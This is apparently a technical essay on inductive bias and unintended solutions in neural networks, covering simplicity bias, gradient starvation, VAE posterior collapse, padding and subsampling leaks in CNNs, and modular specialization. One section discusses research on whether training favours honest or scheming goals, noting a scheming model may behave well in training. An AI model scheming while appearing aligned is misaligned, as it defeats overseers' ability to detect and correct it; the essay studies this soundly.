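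Locatello and colleagues proved that this is impossible without inductive biases. Suppose two or more independent, continuous factors, z, generate the images. Their theorem states that infinitely many invertible functions f mix the factors completely, so that every number in f(z) depends on every factor, and yet f(z) has exactly the same probability distribution as z. The proof constructs these functions:

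1. Replace each factor by its percentile, so that its values spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Rotate the result. Independent standard normal values form a perfectly round cloud, which looks the same from every angle. Choose a rotation in which every new number mixes all the old ones.
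4. Undo the conversions in steps 2 and 1, so that the numbers return to their original ranges.

With two factors, a rotation by 45 degrees gives (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2. Each has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. They are therefore still independent standard normal values, but neither corresponds to a single factor.

For any model that draws images from the true factors, a second model can start from the mixed numbers, undo the mixing and draw the same images. Both models produce every image with the same probability, so a method that receives only images cannot identify the true factors. This is worse than the sum-and-difference code for apples and pears. That code changed how the numbers were distributed, so a designer who knew the usual spread of apple orders might have noticed something odd.

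Locatello and colleagues call their result "perhaps unsurprising", since researchers had proved similar things about separating mixed signals. They also say that the result doesn't make the task hopeless in practice. Success requires a bias in the learner that picks out one solution, and data with a structure that makes this solution the true one. A bias that reliably picks the wrong factors meets the first requirement but not the second.

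They then tested whether existing methods had such biases. They trained more than 12,000 models with the same architecture, using six methods, six strengths of each method's special training term, 50 random starts and seven sets of mostly synthetic images. They scored the results with six measures of disentanglement that use the true factors. On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in scores. Method and strength together explained 59 percent, and the random start accounted for the rest. Because of the random start, runs with a bad setting often outscored runs with a good one.

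A designer without labels couldn't pick out the lucky runs either, because scores that need no labels, such as how well the model reconstructed its input, did not reliably track disentanglement. Copying the best settings from one data set to another did at least as well as a random choice in 59.3 percent of trials when the measure of disentanglement stayed the same, and in 54.9 percent when it changed too. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that different measures don't always count the same representations as disentangled.

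One finding shows that training can closely follow an objective without achieving its purpose. Most of the methods penalize correlation between the numbers in a code. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number, and the penalty applies to values drawn at random from that range, but researchers normally use the means as the representation. As the penalty grew stronger, the random draws generally became less correlated while the means generally became more correlated. The exception was the one method that penalized the means directly.

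### What training learns first

Unlike Bayes' rule, gradient descent involves time, so a solution that forms early can reduce the error so much that little signal remains for learning anything else.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied this with data whose predictive features were of known simplicity. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. For one of the numbers, a single cut at zero separated the two classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four cuts. Shah and colleagues randomly rotated the 50 directions so that the simple one was not just the first number on the list. Any one of the 50 features was enough for perfect accuracy.

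To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its connection with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex, banded features at once had no effect, even on the networks' confidence. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and a wide network did so even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. When the simple feature was removed, networks learned the complex features and reached 100 percent accuracy, so they had the ability and enough data to learn them.

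The same thing happened with images made of a handwritten digit above a photograph, where a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In another test, the simple feature predicted the label only 95 percent of the time, while each complex feature, now with seven bands, still predicted it perfectly. Networks relied on the simple feature anyway and got about 95 percent on new examples. With enough data, Bayes' rule would favor the more accurate solution, unless the prior excluded it. The networks got between 98 and almost 100 percent on their training examples, so they had apparently memorized most of the exceptions, which left little training error for the complex features to reduce. A search over learning rates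 and other settings didn't help, though Shah and colleagues note that this doesn't prove no setting would.

All of this depends on purpose-built data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work lacked a general definition of a feature. They define features rigorously for networks with one hidden layer and establish simplicity bias in those networks.

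Gradient starvation is a likely mechanism. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow down the learning of rare ones. Cross-entropy, the usual objective for classification, penalizes a network for giving the right class a low probability. With two classes, the strength of an example's training signal is 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m measures how strongly the network favors the right class. When the network favors neither class, m is 0 and the signal is 0.5. Once a fast-learned feature has raised m to 5, the signal is 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. The example then provides almost no signal for learning a slower feature it also contains.

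*Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates this with two crescents of points, one for each class. When the crescents overlapped slightly in the horizontal direction, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. When a small shift opened a narrow gap between them, the network learned a nearly straight line through the gap, very close to the points, and did not use the vertical direction. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary. The paper also proves, for a simplified model of a wide network with two interacting features, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one, rather than only delaying it.

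An experiment with colored digits supports the mechanism by blocking it. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could give at most 75 percent accuracy, while color matched the label 80 or 90 percent of the time in training. In the test images, color matched only 10 percent of the time. Ordinary training reached 91.1 percent on the training images and 23.7 percent on the test images. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which stops the network from becoming very confident and so keeps the training signal alive, raised the test figure to 68.4 percent. A network trained on gray images got 73.0. The penalized network had still learned color, but it had learned shape as well. (The experimenters tuned the penalty using the test images, so the result says more about the cause than about how well the remedy would work elsewhere.)

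*Gradient Starvation* also discusses a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book can learn chess or learn to follow the arrows, and once it follows the arrows, training no longer pushes it to learn anything more. These experiments concern features of the input rather than internal parts, but training on such a book would not push a network with a built-in planner to use the planner either.

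### Disuse in variational autoencoders

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, has a designed structure that researchers have often watched fall into disuse. It consists of two networks. The encoder turns an input x, such as a sentence, into a short list of numbers z, the latent variable, and the decoder predicts x from z. The designer means z to hold the main features of the input. The encoder gives a probability distribution q(z|x) instead of a single value, and a fixed distribution p(z), usually the standard normal, describes z before any input. Training maximizes

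average of log p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the decoder predicts x from z. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. It penalizes putting information into z. For one latent number with mean 2 and variance 0.1, the penalty is about 2.7, so using that code improves the objective only if it raises the log probability of x by more than 2.7 on average. If the encoder gives the standard normal for every input, the penalty is zero and z carries no information. Researchers call it posterior collapse when the encoder does this and the decoder's output no longer depends on z.

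A strong decoder makes collapse more likely. Rearranging the objective shows why:

log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

Here log p(x) is the log probability that the whole model gives to the input, and p(z|x) is the distribution over z that the decoder implies once x is known. An LSTM decoder for text predicts each word from the words before it, so it can write sentences without z. If it could also give every sentence its true probability without z, the average of log p(x) would already be at its maximum. Using z could not raise the score, and any mismatch between the encoder and p(z|x) would lower it. Ignoring z would therefore score at least as well as any other solution, for any amount of data.

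Real decoders aren't perfect, so z could still help a little. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) attributes the collapse that happens anyway to timing. At the start, z is unrelated to x in both networks. The decoder begins to use z, but the encoder lags and still gives nearly the same distribution for every input, so the mismatch term penalizes the decoder for using z. Training can remove the mismatch by improving the encoder or by making the decoder stop using z, and in practice it does the latter. He and colleagues saw this in a small model with a single latent number. For a while, the values implied by the decoder spread out while the encoder's stayed near zero, and then the spread disappeared.

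Their remedy was to train the encoder almost to convergence before each decoder update, usually for no more than the first five passes through the data. On a set of Yahoo texts, a model trained the ordinary way used none of its 32 latent numbers and had a prediction error of 329.0. With the remedy, it used 8 and the error was 328.2. This is good evidence that the lag matters, because the remedy changed neither the architecture nor the objective. But an LSTM with no latent variable scored 328.0, so using z could improve the objective very little on this data. On Yelp restaurant reviews, the model trained with the remedy had a lower error than the plain LSTM, 356.9 compared with 358.1.

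Reducing the KL penalty to a fifth of its normal weight forces the model to use the latent structure more. On the Yahoo texts, the model then used about 20 latent dimensions but became worse at its task, with its error rising to 332.2. The remedy proposed by He et al. made training two to four times slower. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) accepts their explanation and offers a way around the lag that takes less computation.

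Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, argue that collapse requires neither a lagging encoder nor a strong decoder. (The ELBO is the training objective above.) They analyzed a VAE whose decoder can only take weighted sums and then add random noise of variance σ². Its encoder can match p(z|x) exactly, but collapse still occurs because log p(x) itself has local maxima where some latent numbers go unused. They proved that the rest of the objective adds no other local maxima.

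The noise level determines whether training can get stuck there. If the data vary along some direction with variance 0.5 and the noise variance σ² is fixed at 1, the noise already accounts for more variation than the data contain, and using a latent number for that direction would lower the model's score. If σ² is 0.1, the noise is too small to account for the variation, and using the latent number raises the score. Many public VAE programs fix σ² at 1.

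Lucas and colleagues then trained ordinary nonlinear VAEs with 200 latent variables on images of handwritten digits. They counted a latent variable as collapsed if its KL divergence from the prior was below 0.01 for at least 99 percent of inputs.

| σ² at the start | Collapsed, σ² fixed | Collapsed, σ² learned | Final score, σ² learned (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% | −1,022 |
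| 1 | 27% | 48% | −1,011 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 29% | −1,025 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23% | −1,031 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 27% | −1,039 |

With a fixed σ², more noise meant more collapse, as the linear analysis predicts. When the model learned σ², the value ended between about 1.2 and 1.3 from every start, but the share of collapsed latent numbers still ranged from 23 to 74 percent depending on where σ² started. The model with the best score left nearly half of its latent numbers unused, so choosing by score would not have selected the one that used the most of them.

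The two explanations are compatible, because the first concerns which network learns faster and the second concerns which solutions the objective makes stable. He and colleagues worked mainly with text and with decoders that predict each word from earlier ones, where there is no σ² to set. Lucas and colleagues worked with images and weaker decoders. They showed that collapse can happen without lag, but not that lag is harmless in text models, where reducing it brought z back into use. A designer who wants a VAE to use its latent variable might have to deal with both problems.

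### Whether goals have an inductive bias

In these experiments the competing solutions were easy to describe: a single cut or several, an informative code or an empty one. Some AI safety researchers want to ask the same question about traits such as honesty or scheming. *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a research agenda on language models, gives two reasons. Developers can never train a model on every situation it will meet. Also, a model that schemes may behave just as well in training as one that doesn't, so penalizing bad behavior may not remove the scheming. If training had a built-in tendency to find the aligned solution, developers could rely on that tendency in both cases.

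In the discussion of the agenda, one reader objected that "inductive bias" normally describes something at a much lower level than scheming, and asked whether the term was meant as a metaphor here. The agenda's author agreed about the usual meaning and prefers to talk about "generalization propensities", but thinks that any account of these larger tendencies must be consistent with what researchers know about simpler cases.

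Mitchell's definition of bias is broad enough to cover goals, because when two goals produce the same behavior in training, something has to determine which one the model ends up with. The reader's doubt is more convincing as a point about measurement. Shah and colleagues could count the cuts a feature required, then shuffle the feature to see whether the network used it. Nobody has a comparable count for an honest goal and a deceptive one, so we can't give them bit lengths like those in the odds example. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect misaligned solutions to be simpler in many cases, because they can skip the edge cases and subtle distinctions of human values. That is plausible, but they offer their theory only as a proof of concept and have not measured the complexity of any goal. Even without agreeing on what makes a goal simple, researchers can change the training data or method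 and test which traits appear, as the agenda proposes.

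## Does a hard constraint guarantee the intended use?

If a hard constraint excludes every unintended solution, the designer no longer has to predict which solution training will prefer. The usual example is the convolutional neural network (CNN), a common design for recognizing images. An idealized CNN is translation-invariant, meaning it gives the same answer wherever an object appears in the picture. The CNNs people normally build can also express solutions that depend on position, and training often finds them. The claim in *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* that a CNN "can only express translation-invariant solutions" is therefore true only of an idealized CNN.

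### How convolution restricts a network

In an ordinary layer, each input pixel has a separate weight for each output value. With a 32×32 input and an output of the same size, that makes about a million weights, and learning to detect an ear in one corner doesn't help the layer detect an ear in another. A convolutional layer instead has a small grid of weights called a kernel. It places the kernel over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, adds up the results, and repeats this at the next position. The layer uses the same weights at every position, which is called weight sharing, so with a 5×5 kernel it has only 25 weights.

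For example, take a row of seven pixels and a kernel that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbor:

0 0 1 1 0 0 0 → 0 1 0 −1 0 0

0 0 0 1 1 0 0 → 0 0 1 0 −1 0

Moving the input one step to the right moves the output one step to the right. This property is equivariance. Invariance is the stronger property that the output doesn't change at all. For an operation f and a shift T,

equivariance: f(T(x)) = T(f(x))

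invariance: f(T(x)) = f(x)

Convolution provides only equivariance. To get invariance, many CNNs end with global pooling, which keeps the largest or the average value of each feature over the whole image. In the example, the largest value is 1 in both rows.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, prove that if shifting the image only shifts a layer's output, the sum of that output over all positions stays the same, because it adds the same numbers in a different order. The proof holds for any weights, so training cannot undo the result. But it requires that nothing is lost at the edges of the image and that every layer computes an output at every position, and most CNNs meet neither condition.

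In *Tracking Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Myburgh, Mouton and Davel (2021) studied small networks without global pooling, which had three convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. When they shifted the input, the output of the last convolutional layer still changed noticeably. The fully connected layers, which had to learn invariance, removed more of this sensitivity than the convolutional layers had. They found this counterintuitive, but it is what one would expect if convolution provides only equivariance.

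### Finding position from the border

When the center of a kernel is on an edge pixel, part of the kernel lies outside the image. Most CNNs use "same" convolution with zero padding, which fills the missing places with zeros so that the output is the same size as the input.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a convolutional network can learn to classify images by an object's position. They placed an identical patch at the top left or the bottom right of an image and trained a network to distinguish the two locations. The network had one convolutional layer with a single 5×5 kernel, zero padding, a ReLU (a function that turns negative values into zero) and global max pooling. It classified the images perfectly, whereas a translation-invariant network could only have guessed.

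A row of five pixels is enough to show how. Suppose the kernel is three pixels wide and its weights make each output a copy of the pixel to its right. If the only bright pixel is at the right-hand end, the result is

0 0 0 0 1 → 0 0 0 1 0

and global max pooling gives 1. If the bright pixel is at the left-hand end, the output that would copy it lies one step outside the image, where the layer never computes anything:

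1 0 0 0 0 → 0 0 0 0 0

Global max pooling now gives 0, so the network can distinguish left from right. Kayhan and van Gemert's remedy is "full" convolution, which adds more padding and also computes the outputs just outside the image. This restores the missing 1, so both cases give 1.

They tested the remedy on a task in which absolute position should not matter. Each image had a red and a green block on a black background, and the network had to determine whether red was to the left of green. In training, the blocks were always near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was, so the network could use either the order of the colors or the height of the blocks. One test set kept this arrangement and another swapped the heights. The table shows the average accuracy of a four-layer network over ten runs, and how often each type of convolution uses each pixel in a row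 of five when the kernel is three wide.

| Convolution | Uses of each pixel | Matching positions | Swapped positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Valid" (kernel stays inside the image) | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| "Same", zero padding | 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| "Same", circular padding | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| "Full", zero padding | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so an accuracy of 8.4 percent means that the network was mostly classifying by height. This is repurposing in a very common component. Designers add padding to preserve the size of the image, and the trained network used it to locate the blocks. (Circular padding fills the gaps with pixels from the opposite edge. This treats all positions equally but puts things side by side that were far apart, which probably explains the lower accuracy.)

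The effect also extends far from the border. Kayhan and van Gemert shrank photographs to 56×56 pixels, put each in one of two opposite corners of a black square, and surrounded the square with a black border of increasing width. ResNet-18, a standard image network, could still learn to tell the corners apart with a border of 128 pixels. In a 224×224 image, a common input size, every pixel is within 112 pixels of an edge. The effect spreads inward because each layer computes its output from neighborhoods of the previous layer's output. A network whose features were each limited to a 33×33 pixel region failed once the border was wide.

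Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether networks trained only to classify objects also encode position. They froze the networks and trained a small probe to output the same image for every input, a gradient from dark on the left to bright on the right. The probe could do this only if the network's features contained horizontal position. The correlation with the correct gradient was 0.01 when the probe received the image itself, 0.74 when it received features from VGG16 and 0.93 with features from ResNet-152. Removing the zero padding from VGG16 reduced the correlation to 0.38. The swapped positions in the red-green test show that a smaller network also used position information.

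Using position can improve a network's predictions. When Islam and colleagues trained VGG16 to label every pixel of a photograph with the kind of object it belonged to, removing the padding cut the score from 23.1 to 12.3. Sky is usually at the top of a photograph, so knowing how high a pixel is in the image helps. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) found that position information can help or hurt depending on the task. Kayhan and van Gemert agree that a network should use position when it distinguishes the classes. Using position counts as misuse only if the designer chose convolution to keep position out.

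### Does full convolution close the gap?

Full convolution seemed to fix the problem without adding much training time. With 50 training images for each of 1,000 classes, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4 to 31.1 percent, and training took 15 percent longer. With the full training set, the two types of convolution performed about equally well.

In *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022) found a flaw in the red-green test. Its background was black, and black pixels have the value zero, so zero padding was indistinguishable from the background. When they repeated the test on a gray background, full convolution with zero padding scored 100 percent on matching positions and 4.8 percent on swapped ones. It still used every pixel equally often, but the zeros now formed a visible frame around the image. Padding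 with copies of the nearest edge pixel raised the score on swapped positions to 95 percent.

Even that didn't make the network invariant. Lin and colleagues moved the two blocks together from the top of the image to the bottom and checked whether the answer changed. It should never change, but in every version of the network it changed on at least 18 percent of the paths. They also tried padding with random values that resembled the nearby pixels. Large networks trained on photographs still developed a consistent pattern of position in their features, most noticeably in the first ten passes through the data. They concluded that the pattern depends more on training than on the kind of padding.

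Lin and colleagues also criticize Islam and colleagues' probe. When they trained several copies of the same network, the probe's score varied more between copies than between types of padding, so the exact correlations don't mean much. However, Lin and colleagues' better measure also shows that training greatly strengthens the pattern. They say their results discredit the red-green test as a measure of position information but do not show that full convolution is useless.

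### Finding position from skipped pixels

The network in the red-green test also skipped positions, which may be another reason why its answers changed as the blocks moved. To save computation, most CNNs keep only every second value at several stages, which is called subsampling. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with max pooling, which here replaces each pair of neighboring values with the larger one:

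0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 → 0 1 0 1

1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 → 1 1 1 1

The second row is the first moved one step to the right, with the last pixel wrapped around to the front. Their outputs average 0.5 and 1, so global average pooling gives different results. This is aliasing, a distortion that occurs when samples are too far apart to capture fine detail.

After subsampling, only shifts by a multiple of the total subsampling factor leave the result exactly unchanged. Azulay and Weiss report a factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so exact invariance holds for one in 60 horizontal shifts and one in 60 vertical ones, or one in 3,600 overall. They also measured how often moving an image by one pixel changed a network's top answer. The rate was as high as 30 percent for photographs shrunk and placed on a black background, and between 5 and 14 percent in three standard networks for crops like those used in training.

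Zhang's remedy is to blur the values before skipping any. In the example, blurring turns the two outputs into [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] and [0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75], which have the same average. With the strongest blur, ResNet-50 gave the same answer for two shifted versions of an image 2.1 percentage points more often. Accuracy also improved, by up to 0.9 points.

However, blurring doesn't restore the guarantee. Azulay and Weiss show why with a single bright pixel. After blurring and subsampling, it becomes 0 4 4 0 in one position and 1 6 1 0 in the next. Both add up to 8, but if the next step sets every value of 5 or less to zero, only the 6 remains. Whether this happens depends on the weights learned in training. In their tests on shrunken photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed the answers of networks with blurring about 15 percent of the time.

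Removing subsampling does work. Azulay and Weiss trained a CNN that never skipped a position on 32×32-pixel images, and one-pixel shifts never changed its prediction, even for objects at sizes it had not seen in training. Its accuracy was about 80 percent, similar to that of a network with subsampling. The extra computation would make this approach impractical for large images.

In each of these cases, the constraint was weaker than people believed, and training did not get around any constraint that actually applied. People knew that convolution was equivariant and assumed that the whole network was too. A designer who wants a guarantee has to prove it for the complete network, including its padding and subsampling.

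### Is it worth building the symmetry in?

Designers can also use data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly shifted or rotated copies of each example so that it learns the symmetry. This is a soft preference, and its effect depends on the data. Azulay and Weiss found that image networks trained this way were stable mainly for images that resembled their training set. Photographers tend to center their subjects and fill the frame with them, so a small dog near the edge of a picture is unusual. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) examined 410 image classifiers and found that larger models, more data and better training methods improved equivariance much more than Zhang's blur did. But the learned equivariance was weaker on test images than on training images, and weaker still on unfamiliar kinds of image.

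Much of the recent evidence at larger scales comes from physics and chemistry. If a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms should rotate with it. Some networks guarantee this by using only operations that are equivariant under rotation, while others learn it from rotated examples.

Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, measured how much of a network's error comes from imperfect symmetry. They rotated the input, ran the network, rotated the prediction back, and repeated this for many rotations. An equivariant network would give the same prediction every time. For squared error,

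total error = error of the average prediction + spread around the average

Suppose the right answer is 12 and a model predicts 9 and 11 for two rotations of the same input. The average prediction is 10, which has a squared error of 4, and the variance of the predictions is 1. The total error is 5, and 20 percent of it comes from imperfect symmetry. In three molecular tasks, this share fell to 2 percent or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. Equivariant networks can be 10 to 100 times slower, partly because their code is less optimized, so Shen and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks may achieve lower error for the same computing time.

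Direct comparisons are more favorable to built-in symmetry. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained an equivariant transformer and a standard one to predict how rigid objects move and collide. With little data, the equivariant transformer did much better, but data augmentation closed that gap if training repeated the examples thousands of times. With plentiful data, the equivariant transformer had about half the error at every amount of compute they tested, over a thousandfold range. However, they tested only one task and measured compute in theoretical operations, and real training times for the same number of operations differed by as much as a factor of ten.

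Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of equivariant networks over unconstrained ones grows with scale. They trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict energies and forces in molecules. In their fitted curves, ten times as much computation reduced the error of an unconstrained network by 28 percent and that of the most elaborate equivariant network by 60 percent. The architectures ranked in the same order when they measured training time in hours. These architectures differ in more than symmetry, though, so symmetry may not account for the whole gap.

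Imperfect symmetry causes only 2 percent of the error, yet removing it could halve the error, probably because Shen and colleagues' measure assumes the average prediction stays the same. An equivariant architecture also changes how the network learns everything else, because training searches only functions with the right symmetry. One of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments fits this explanation. They added a training penalty for errors on rotated copies, which encouraged symmetry without giving the network the better-performing architecture, and the error fell no faster with computation than before.

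Researchers who model proteins have not settled on one approach. Brehmer and colleagues note that AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 system for predicting protein structures, uses a non-equivariant architecture. *Proteina* (2025), which describes a generator of protein structures, relies on random rotations and reports approximate equivariance. Shen and colleagues found that after a million training steps, imperfect symmetry accounted for up to about 6 percent of that model's error, depending on how much noise the input contained. *ProteinAE* (2025) reports state-of-the-art reconstruction of protein structures without built-in equivariance. By contrast, *Hierarchical Hybrid-Coordinate Flow Matching for Accurate and Physically Plausible Apo-to-Holo Protein Generation* (2026) describes a generator that requires consistency under rotations and shifts. Its predictions differ by about 0.0005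 ångström on average when the input moves, a tiny fraction of an atom's width.

That generator is deliberately not equivariant under reflection. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of amino acids of one handedness, so a protein's mirror image is not an equally good protein. Brehmer and colleagues' transformer includes reflections, which suits colliding objects. If a designer copied its symmetry into a protein model, the constraint would hold exactly but enforce the wrong property.

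If a designer only wants accuracy, the choice between built-in and learned symmetry depends on the task and on how fast the equivariant code runs. But low average error does not guarantee symmetry, because learned symmetry is least reliable on inputs unlike the training data.

### What a symmetry leaves open

Enforcing the right symmetry exactly still doesn't determine what the parts of a network represent. Suppose a convolutional layer produces two numbers at every position, and the designer wants them to represent the amounts of red and green. Training could instead produce their sum and difference, as with the apples and pears, and the next layer could undo the change. Both versions shift exactly with the image and give the same output. Equivariance restricts how values at different positions are related, but not what the values mean.

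The same is true of the physics simulator with a computer inside it. Known physics has no preferred place or direction, so a faithful simulator would be equivariant under shifts and rotations. A computer made of simulated atoms works equally well in any position and orientation, so requiring this symmetry doesn't rule it out.

A hard constraint can guarantee the intended use when the purpose is a mathematical property. If the designer uses convolution only so that shifts don't change the answer, a CNN without the two leaks guarantees this. A constraint can also fix a meaning if it leaves only one solution that fits the data, as setting b = 3 does in the apple network. To make part of a large network represent diamonds, a designer would need an equally specific constraint, and symmetries are far too general for that.

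## When do separate modules take on separate jobs?

A designer can divide a network into modules with separate parameters and hope that each learns a different part of the task. For example, a network that must add some pairs of numbers and multiply others might get two modules, one meant for each operation. Dividing the network doesn't ensure this outcome, because training can also spread both operations across both modules, or put both in one module and leave the other unused.

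### Modules with a known right answer

With real data, nobody knows the correct division of labor, so it is hard to tell whether modules have found it. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, avoided this problem by making data from known rules. In the simplest version, each example contains two random numbers and a label c that names one of R rules. The right answer is

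y = α_c·x₁ + β_c·x₂

so one rule might be x₁ + x₂ and another 3x₁ − x₂. They made similar data for recurrent networks and for attention. Every modular network had exactly R modules, one for each rule.

They compared four designs. In the table, f is a whole network, f_m is module m, ŷ_m is that module's output, and p_m is that output's weight in the final answer.

| Model | Formula | What sets the weights |
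|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | ŷ = f(x, c) | nothing, as there is only one network |
| Modular | ŷ_m, p_m = f_m(x, c); ŷ = Σ p_m·ŷ_m | each module scores itself, using the numbers and the rule |
| Modular-op | ŷ_m = f_m(x, c); p = g(c); ŷ = Σ p_m·ŷ_m | a learned function of the rule alone |
| GT-Modular | ŷ_m = f_m(x, c); ŷ = Σ c_m·ŷ_m | the true rule (c_m is 1 for its module and 0 for the rest) |

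GT stands for "ground truth". Given enough capacity, each design can express everything the designs below it can. The ordinary modular network could therefore behave exactly like the one with assigned modules if training found the right parameters.

Mittal and colleagues measured two kinds of failure. Collapse means that some modules go unused, and one of their measures of it is

collapse = 1 − R × (share of activation that goes to the least-used module)

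Poor specialization means that the active module doesn't depend on the rule. One measure of this uses mutual information, which is how much knowing the active module reveals about the rule:

inverse mutual information = 1 − (mutual information between module and rule) / log R

Zero is the best score on both measures and 1 is the worst. For two rules and two modules they give:

| Module 1's weight on rule 1 / rule 2 | Collapse | Inverse mutual information |
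|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 0 | 0.47 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 100% / 100% | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, each module does half of the work and neither has specialized at all, so an even workload is not evidence that modules have separate jobs.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. The networks with assigned modules performed best in most comparisons and learned faster. Ordinary modular networks usually beat monolithic ones, but often only by a small margin. Their modules specialized more than randomly activated ones would, but far less than the assigned ones. Good specialization helped most on tasks with many rules, but collapse and poor specialization also got worse as the number of rules grew. Choosing the module from the rule label alone helped slightly.

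Unlike in the apple network, the intended solution here performs better than the others. The network can express it, but training doesn't find it. A shortage of data can't be the reason, because every training step used new examples. But Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings, so better settings might close part of the gap.

### How narrow must the connection be?

Two modules that can exchange information freely don't have to take on separate jobs. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested how much a designer has to restrict the exchange. They trained pairs of recurrent subnetworks with 100 neurons each. Each subnetwork received a different handwritten digit, and the pair had to output one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other if not. A subnetwork can do its part by recognizing its own digit and sending the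 other subnetwork only a parity bit, which indicates whether that digit is odd or even.

Let p be the fraction of possible connections between the subnetworks that actually exist. Béna and Goodman measured structural modularity with a standard quantity, Q, which compares the share of connections inside modules with the share expected if the network were wired at random. For two equal, densely connected subnetworks it is

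Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p)

Q is 0 when every possible connection exists and 0.5 when the subnetworks are completely separate.

They measured specialization in three ways:

- They passed each subnetwork's output through a bottleneck of five neurons, retrained only the final layer, and checked how well it could identify each digit.
- They searched for the 5 percent of weights that best recognized a digit, and counted how many belonged to the subnetwork that saw it.
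- They measured how similar a subnetwork's activity stayed when one digit was fixed and the other varied.

On the first and third measures, specialization began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, where fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction remained. The weight-based measure rose substantially from about Q = 0.4, where roughly 1,100 remained. Even at Q = 0.35, on a scale that ends at 0.5, the subnetworks showed little or no specialization on any measure.

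A hundred connections can still carry much more than one bit, because each can take a range of values and change at every time step. A designer therefore can't determine a channel's capacity by counting its connections. The objective also doesn't penalize extra communication. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), a longer study in *Nature Communications*, test accuracy rose with the number of connections, so training favored using the connections available.

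The later study reduced the modules to 25 neurons and still found only weak specialization at Q above 0.4. Béna and Goodman then varied the data and the architecture. They found that specialization required separable features. When the two digits were usually the same, recognizing one usually identified the other, and the modules did not specialize. The modules specialized more when each received letters from a separate part of the alphabet, because learning one set of letters helps less with the other.

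Scarce resources also encouraged specialization, but which resource mattered most depended on the inputs. If each module received only its own digit, the number of connections between modules had the largest effect. If both received both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules specialized only when one was too small to recognize both digits. Specialization also depended on the output stage. When each module had its own output layer and the network used the more confident answer, a single module often learned to produce all the answers, so it needed information about both digits.

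Specialization also changed while a network was processing an input. It dropped as soon as well-connected modules began to communicate. With noisy images it kept dropping, since the modules could gain from exchanging information at every step. A designer who tests modules only at the start of processing could easily overestimate how separate they are.

The weak specialization is more striking because these networks are tiny and their task suits a division into two parts. The results support using narrow connections to get specialization, but the connections may have to be far narrower than a designer would guess.

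### What a module has to be shielded from

Limiting communication between modules isn't enough to keep their jobs separate if a module's own inputs and outputs involve another job. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) works out exactly how this happens in linear networks.

Their example is an agent that must walk to one of eight objects. Three features describe each object: large or small, square or circle, red or blue. The agent also receives a code that identifies the object, such as "number 5". It has to produce a series of turns, which depend on the features, and a memorized behavior that is unique to the object. In general, with n features coded as +1 or −1 and N = 2ⁿ objects, the data are

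inputs = [n features, k_x copies of the identity code]

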